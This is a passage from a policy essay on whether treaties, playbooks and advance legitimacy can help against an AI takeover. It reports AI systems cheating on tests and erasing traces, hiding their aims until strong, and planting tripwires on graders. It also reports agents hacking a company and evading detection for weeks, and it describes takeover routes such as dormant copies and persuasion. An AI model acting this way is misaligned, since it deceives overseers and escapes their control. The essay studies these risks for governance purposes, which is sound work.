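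In a multinational version, several states would make the threat together. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would come close to this. A coalition is harder to accuse of seeking dominance than a single rival, and its members could cut off chips and money as well as attack computers. But it would be slower than one state, and more people would know about the operation before it began.

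### When approval becomes a pretext

A government could use a rule about dangerous AI to attack a rival's economy or steal its technology. Cyprus shows the danger of giving broad consent in advance. When it became independent in 1960, it accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act to restore its constitutional order. On 15 July 1974, officers backed by the Greek government overthrew the Cypriot president. Turkey cited the treaty and landed troops five days later, but its forces went on to occupy more than a third of the island and are still there.

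The treaty stated a purpose but did not limit the means or duration of action, or appoint anyone to review it. The ship-boarding agreements are much harder to abuse because they define the target, the permitted acts and who keeps control of the cargo. An AI agreement could authorise a brief suspension of listed accounts and nothing else. A state that went further would have to justify its additional actions on other grounds.

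Loose arguments about legitimacy can be reused in cases they were not made for. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia without Security Council approval to stop atrocities in Kosovo, and some lawyers defended the campaign as "illegal but legitimate". Chesterman observes that Russia later cited such arguments when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The parallel is imperfect, because in 2014 President Putin relied more on Western recognition of Kosovo's independence than on the bombing. Russia might well have taken Crimea without a precedent to cite. Still, Russia could use the precedent to justify itself to undecided governments, and doing so was easy because the exception had no written conditions.

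One reason to write down the conditions for fast national action early is that, without them, a government that strikes a foreign data centre will invent a justification on the day, and others will reuse it for whatever they want to do next. Written conditions also give bystanders a standard for judging whether an action is an abuse, though they can't restrain a government that doesn't care what bystanders think.

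### Vetoes and frightened governments

A veto could block emergency measures in the Security Council or in the MIRI draft's Executive Council. Negotiators could avoid this by letting any one designated state trigger a measure, but then the most nervous of those states would decide for everyone.

Requiring some members, but not all, to agree to a suspension might be a reasonable compromise. Imagine five states, each with a 90% chance of supporting a justified suspension in time and a 2% chance each year of supporting an unjustified one. If all five must agree, a justified suspension goes ahead only 59% of the time. If any one can trigger it, there is nearly a 10% chance of an unjustified suspension each year. If any two can, justified suspensions almost always go ahead, and the yearly chance of an unjustified one falls to about 0.4%. These figures assume that the states judge independently,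 so the two that agree should not belong to the same alliance. The United States and China are unlikely to accept such a rule for anything more drastic than a short suspension.

Countries can also seek a judgement from the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In March 2022 it condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to five, six days after the invasion began. That is quick for a body of 193 members and might be fast enough to review an emergency measure, but not to authorise one.

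A government facing extinction will almost certainly act regardless of what anyone has approved, but advance legitimacy is meant mainly to influence how other governments respond. They have to decide within hours whether to help, stand aside or retaliate, and they may not believe that extinction is near.

Even frightened governments have sought international approval when they could get it quickly. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba to stop the delivery of Soviet missiles. The next day, the Organization of American States endorsed it with no votes against, using procedures from a regional defence treaty signed in 1947. The quarantine took effect on 24 October. Kennedy would probably have gone ahead anyway, and the Soviet ships may have turned back for purely military reasons. But his officials wanted the endorsement because a blockade is traditionally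 an act of war, and the vote let them present this one as a collective measure. They could get it in a day only because the treaty was already in place and the delegates were already in Washington.

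## Whether any of this counts if the takeover is sudden

Kennedy had a day to collect an endorsement. If an AI system takes control before anyone recognises a crisis, governments won't have even that long, and treaties, shared reports, playbooks and advance approvals may all be worthless. This objection would apply even if slow institutions finished everything on time.

A takeover can be sudden even if the takeoff before it is slow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) links sudden loss of control to an AI that reaches superintelligence rapidly. But an AI system could also improve for two years in full view, behaving well, and then seize control in an afternoon. Either way, people would learn of the danger too late to act on it.

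### Five claims inside the objection

Hardly anyone literally believes that there will be no warning, though someone who calls preparation useless may mean this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, answer "maybe" in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think weaker systems have already given plenty of warnings, such as trying to escape in laboratory tests, and that people mostly shrugged them off. But they expect none from the system that finally wins, because "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They also doubt that the danger will grow visibly in step with ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

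A different claim is that the AI will hide its aims until it can win. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because resistance would fail, and strikes once it is strong. Yudkowsky (2026) makes the same argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* and adds some evidence. The latest models can usually detect when someone is testing them, and some have cheated on a programming test and then removed the traces.

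The AI might also defeat or corrupt the response. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity has essentially lost once it faces a hostile superintelligence. Gruetzemacher thinks people could contain some hostile systems, but warns that a contained one might leave dormant copies on scattered devices or talk people out of removing it. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (2026) describes a repair mechanism that failed along with the thing it was meant to repair. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. A playbook that relies on the internet to send orders has a similar weakness if the AI controls the internet.

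Chan and colleagues, among others, worry that the dangerous system will arise inside one company, where outsiders can't see it. The Hugging Face attack supports this concern. OpenAI says in its technical report that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it did not intend to release. A national institute that tests models only before release would never have seen it.

Finally, the first warning serious enough to change governments' minds might be fatal. Yudkowsky compares this to the fall of France in 1940. The French had started building the Maginot Line of forts eleven years earlier, and expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. The Germans got through fast enough to defeat them, and the French had no second chance to build the line correctly. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion following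 another, but it was still too quick to learn from. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, makes a milder claim in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, where she calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Each of these claims counts against a different measure. If the first warning is fatal, a treaty that waits for a danger sign comes too late, but a limit already in force is unaffected. If a company keeps its work secret, outside experts who rely on published results will miss it, though an inspector who works in the building might not. An AI that can corrupt any response makes playbooks useless, but only after someone has built it.

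### Expecting defeat and demanding a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares hold strong versions of most of these claims, but they still want an international treaty because it would take effect before there is a superintelligence to fight. Their support doesn't come from optimism about politics. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky declared survival "unattainable" in 2022 and has been no less pessimistic since.

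Yudkowsky wants AI chips kept in supervised data centres, as in the MIRI draft. He thinks the limit has to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in other countries just as easily. He also thinks partial success is worth little, because shutting down 5% of AI research would delay extinction slightly without saving anyone. If he is right, no state can do this alone, however hard it is to get others to agree.

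Yudkowsky also wants something very close to advance legitimacy, with members announcing beforehand that they would destroy a forbidden data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He argues that wars have often started because one government did not believe another's conditional threat. He cites one historical view that Hitler took Britain's polite warnings about Poland in 1939 as a sign that it would back down. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say members should make every effort to state their intentions clearly, so that they never have to use force. They also expect governments that understood the danger to want to join, so the treaty depends on governments sharing that understanding.

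So they would keep three of the four contributions and part of the fourth. Their enforcement plan is a response plan, but it targets a government, which can still be frightened or persuaded. They reject only plans that depend on beating a superintelligence after it escapes. Their view is therefore a strong reason both to avoid relying on response and to finish prevention early.

The argument that slow institutions can't help in a sudden takeover depends heavily on the premise that nobody can control a superintelligence. If that premise is wrong, people still pose the dangers that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes, and agreements made beforehand could still matter a good deal.

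### Three ways it could happen

The table compares the four contributions in a takeoff that lasts months, a visible one that lasts days, and a hidden sudden takeover. It assumes each contribution is finished beforehand.

| Contribution | Over months | Visible, over days | Hidden and sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Stop new runs and give time to tighten the rules | Stop runs already covered; no time for new rules | May stop anyone from building the system; no use afterwards |
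| Shared knowledge | Helps governments agree on what is happening | Helps officials recognise it; new reports come too late | Helps only if it led to limits or better security earlier |
| Response playbook | Contains escaped systems, with chances to correct mistakes | Contains a system that spreads slowly enough | Almost nothing |
| Advance legitimacy | Lets states act abroad while others review the evidence | Makes retaliation for a quick suspension less likely | Helps only to enforce limits beforehand |

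In a takeoff over months, all four depend on governments using the early weeks well. They could adopt a treaty that diplomats had already drafted, much as they negotiated the convention after Chernobyl, and a playbook that failed in the first incident could work in the second. But progress could speed up while they are still deciding. Scher and colleagues expect automated AI research to produce much more capable systems within months or a couple of years, and some of the resulting advances could make reliable monitoring impossible.

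If the takeoff is visible but lasts only days, the outcome depends almost entirely on how quickly the AI spreads compared with how quickly people can carry out existing orders. In the earlier example, the same playbook contained a system that doubled its copies every eight hours but failed against one that doubled them every hour. Legitimacy then depends on whether the country acting can show convincing evidence within minutes, and knowledge depends on whether officials learned the signs beforehand.

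Measures can help against a hidden takeover only if they are in place before it begins. A limit on training helps if it stops someone from building the system. Physical security might also help. Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible", and thinks the impossible cases need no response plan. But he thinks engineers could make it possible to regain control in some of them, though still at extreme cost. An AI operating worldwide would need data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, so people could install manual cut-offs, and hardware that prevents autonomous machines from moving without cryptographic permission. He draws on security researchers at RAND, who want to leave a superintelligence only methods with a good chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people.

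International bodies could write standards for such equipment at their usual pace, and countries would benefit from installing it even if their neighbours didn't. Gruetzemacher also thinks it would deter an AI that was weighing its chances of success. But a manual switch helps only if someone has a reason to use it, and a well-hidden AI would try to avoid giving them one.

### An illustration with invented numbers

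The effect of the objection depends on how likely each scenario is and on whether anyone will finish the work. A simple formula combines the two:

value = chance of finishing in time × average usefulness across the scenarios.

Usefulness runs from 0 (no protection) to 1 (complete protection), and the average weights each scenario by its probability. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Over months | Visible, over days | Hidden and sudden |
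|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of a playbook | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Usefulness of prevention | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability, moderate view | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability, sudden-takeover view | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.9 |

Suppose governments have a 0.4 chance of finishing either project in time. On the moderate view, the playbook's average usefulness is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.39, so its value is 0.4 × 0.39 = 0.156. On the sudden-takeover view, its value drops to 0.019, while the value of prevention drops from 0.176 to 0.092. Someone who becomes convinced that a sudden takeover is coming should lose nearly all interest in playbooks, but only about half their interest in prevention.

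The ranking depends most on the assumption that both projects are equally likely to be ready. Governments have set up panels and warning channels much more readily than binding limits, so 0.4 is probably too high for prevention. The playbook becomes the better project if prevention's chance of being ready falls below about 0.35 on the moderate view, or below about 0.08 on the sudden-takeover view.

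If prevention has a 0.2 chance and the playbook keeps its 0.4, the playbook scores 0.156 to prevention's 0.088 on the moderate view, but 0.019 to 0.046 on the sudden-takeover view. The two are equal when a hidden takeover is about 70% likely, if the other scenarios keep the proportions they have on the moderate view. Two officials who agree completely about politics and about what each project does could therefore choose differently because one thinks a hidden takeover is 50% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely.

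Small improvements in the worst case can also matter. If hand-operated cut-offs raised the playbook's usefulness against a hidden takeover from 0 to 0.1, its value on the sudden-takeover view would nearly triple, to 0.055.

The formula leaves out a lot. It treats all three scenarios as equally bad, and the projects as independent, although the same chip register could serve both. It also gives a project the same chance of being ready in each scenario. A takeoff over months would probably give governments some extra time and a strong reason to finish half-built projects, which would make those projects more valuable in that scenario but not in a sudden takeover.

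### How likely a sudden takeover is

Nobody has a reliable way to choose between the two sets of probabilities. Part of the dispute is about whether AI ability will jump. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, argues that nothing stops progress at the human level, and that AI as general as people will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Bostrom gave several reasons why the last stretch could be short. Developers might lack only one insight. An AI that had just learned to read as well as a person could absorb the internet's contents very quickly, or spread onto large amounts of idle hardware.

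The history of language models weakens some of these reasons. Developers trained them on much of the internet long before they reached human ability, and already run them in the largest data centres they can afford. People tend to use up an easy source of improvement as soon as they find it, so less remains for a sudden jump later. A jump caused by a missing insight is harder to rule out. The transformer gave a one-off gain worth nearly two years of ordinary progress, which is large but far short of a leap from human level to superintelligence. The measured speed-ups in AI research also point to a takeoff lasting months or longer, as the first section described.

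But steady improvement in ability can produce a sudden change in what an AI can achieve. Suppose a takeover requires 20 steps, each with the same chance of success, and the AI must get all of them right.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An AI whose reliability rose smoothly from 80% to 99% would go from almost certainly failing at a takeover to probably succeeding. But if it tried at 80%, it would fail 99 times out of 100, and people would probably notice some of the failures. The takeover would come without warning only if the AI judged its chances accurately and waited until they were good.

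This makes the claim about hidden aims more important than the claim about jumps. Several companies run huge numbers of copies of many different models, and all the dangerous ones would have to hold back. Some would probably try too early, unless they coordinate or developers happen to remove the impatient ones. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that companies respond to bad behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. A developer who trains away every attempt it detects might be left with a model that attempts nothing the developer can detect.

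Critics also find the takeover itself vague. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that arguments for sudden loss of control typically don't spell out the physical steps that would lead to catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares do tell one such story in their book, though they stress that it is only an example. In it, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a superintelligence releases a seemingly mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will ask it for cures.

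It would be unreasonable to demand the exact plan of something cleverer than its opponents. But the missing detail matters, because at every physical step people might notice something or a machine might break. In the virus story, the harm takes time to appear, and people fail to respond because they misunderstand what is happening. Monitoring for new pathogens might therefore help even there.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of the relevant abilities, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the risk unusually ambiguous. But that report came out five months before the Hugging Face attack and seven months before Amodei warned about a swarm taking over the internet.

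### What the incidents of 2026 show about warning

OpenAI teams saw misaligned agent activity in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but failed to raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that later generations of agents took over the work and continued undetected for weeks. This fits the view that warnings will come and people will fail to act on them, not the view that there will be no warnings.

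The agents also acted before they could win. They broke into a company, which noticed the attack and reported it. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes agents that planted tripwires to observe what they took to be the grader of their test, even though this could end their own runs. Others refused to join in what one called "clearly infrastructure hacking". The article cautions against inferring malice or loyalty from any of this, since wanting a good score can be reason enough for an agent to deceive. Nothing in these accounts suggests a long-term plan to take control.

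That should give little comfort, because both sides expected weak systems to misbehave clumsily. Suppose such incidents were 90% likely by now if dangerous AIs generally reveal themselves, and 70% likely if the most capable ones will hide. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then raise the chance that AIs reveal themselves from 50% to only about 56%. These figures are also invented, but any pair this close together gives a small change. Investigators can also study only the incidents that somebody discovered.

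Even in this incident, outsiders saw only a small part of what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the activity in May, from which a scientific panel would learn more about whether companies recognise early signs.

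Even a warning that people notice may not lead to useful action. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* sets out conditions for a warning that would. It has to happen, and early enough to matter, and it has to be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a good policy must be ready for them to adopt.

Many frightening events would fail one of these tests. If someone used AI to create a pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI was involved, just as they still dispute the origin of COVID-19. Governments might also respond by buying more AI for medical research. Cyberattacks are different because people get used to them. A 2015 attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline didn't reach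 the pipeline's controls, but drivers remembered it because they couldn't buy petrol.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a disaster caused by a weak AI could lead people to the wrong conclusion. If a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, companies might say they needed to build a more capable AI for defence. They point out that COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses, although a laboratory leak was at least a possible cause.

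The Hugging Face attack meets most of these conditions fairly well. It was sudden, AI was plainly responsible, and it surprised even specialists. DT Next's *Loss of control* reports that Soares called it possibly a "big moment". It hurt few members of the public, though, so it did not greatly shock people outside the field. The response was more than the shrug that Soares and Yudkowsky had described a year earlier. Companies paused some of their training, and Washington and Beijing agreed to a warning channel, but no government imposed a binding limit on training.

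Slow institutions can do most about the last condition, which is having a policy ready. A shock tends to help people who already have a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Iraq. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opening. Agreed definitions should also help, since Apollo Research warns that confusion over what "loss of control" means could make early warning shots hard to identify.

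### If the dangerous run looks ordinary

The strongest objection is that prevention can fail in the same way as response. A dangerous system might come from a training run that inspectors would approve because it looks like dozens of harmless ones, or from one they would never see because it uses less computation than the limit allows.

In the illustration, this reduces prevention's usefulness against a hidden takeover from 0.2 to 0. Prevention's value is then 0.160 on the moderate view and 0.020 on the sudden-takeover view, which leaves it only just ahead of the playbook, at 0.156 and 0.019. If prevention's chance of being ready fell from 0.40 to 0.38, the playbook would be slightly ahead on both views, though neither would be worth much on the sudden-takeover view.

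A dangerous run that looks ordinary would defeat any scheme in which somebody has to judge which runs are dangerous, such as certification by national regulators, embedded evaluators or a treaty that waits for a warning sign. A flat ban on every run above a low limit would still work, because inspectors would count operations and wouldn't need to know a model's goals. An AI would therefore gain nothing by behaving well during its tests.

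A training run below the limit would also defeat the flat ban. Yudkowsky suggests that one way superintelligence might arise is through language models improving their successors by tinkering with what they only partly understand, which might never require one enormous run. He proposes supervising the chips that run AI models as well as those that train them. That would help, though inspectors would still struggle to tell AI research from other work. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, when they wrote it, but that advances in AI would weaken it.

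A ban could even encourage research into algorithms that need less computation, which would undermine it. People who can get only a few chips have the most to gain from such algorithms, and small groups are hard to find. But the ban would also close the large laboratories, where researchers can test new ideas on thousands of chips. It would bring the danger closer only if hidden groups made faster progress than the whole industry does now, which seems unlikely. They could still make the ban fail years earlier than its designers intended.

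Governments therefore face a choice between strict limits that they will probably not agree on and mild ones that a hidden takeover would bypass. If strict limits have a 0.1 chance of being ready and a usefulness of 0.5 in all three scenarios, they are worth 0.05 on either view. If mild limits have a 0.4 chance of being ready and a usefulness of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 in the three scenarios, they are worth more than twice as much as strict limits on the moderate view (0.136), but about a third as much on the sudden-takeover view (0.017).

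The choice is less stark if governments can start with the mild version and tighten it into the strict one. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route from present conditions to their full agreement. A chip register and inspectors inside data centres would be useful under either version, and governments could set them up before deciding how low the limit should be.
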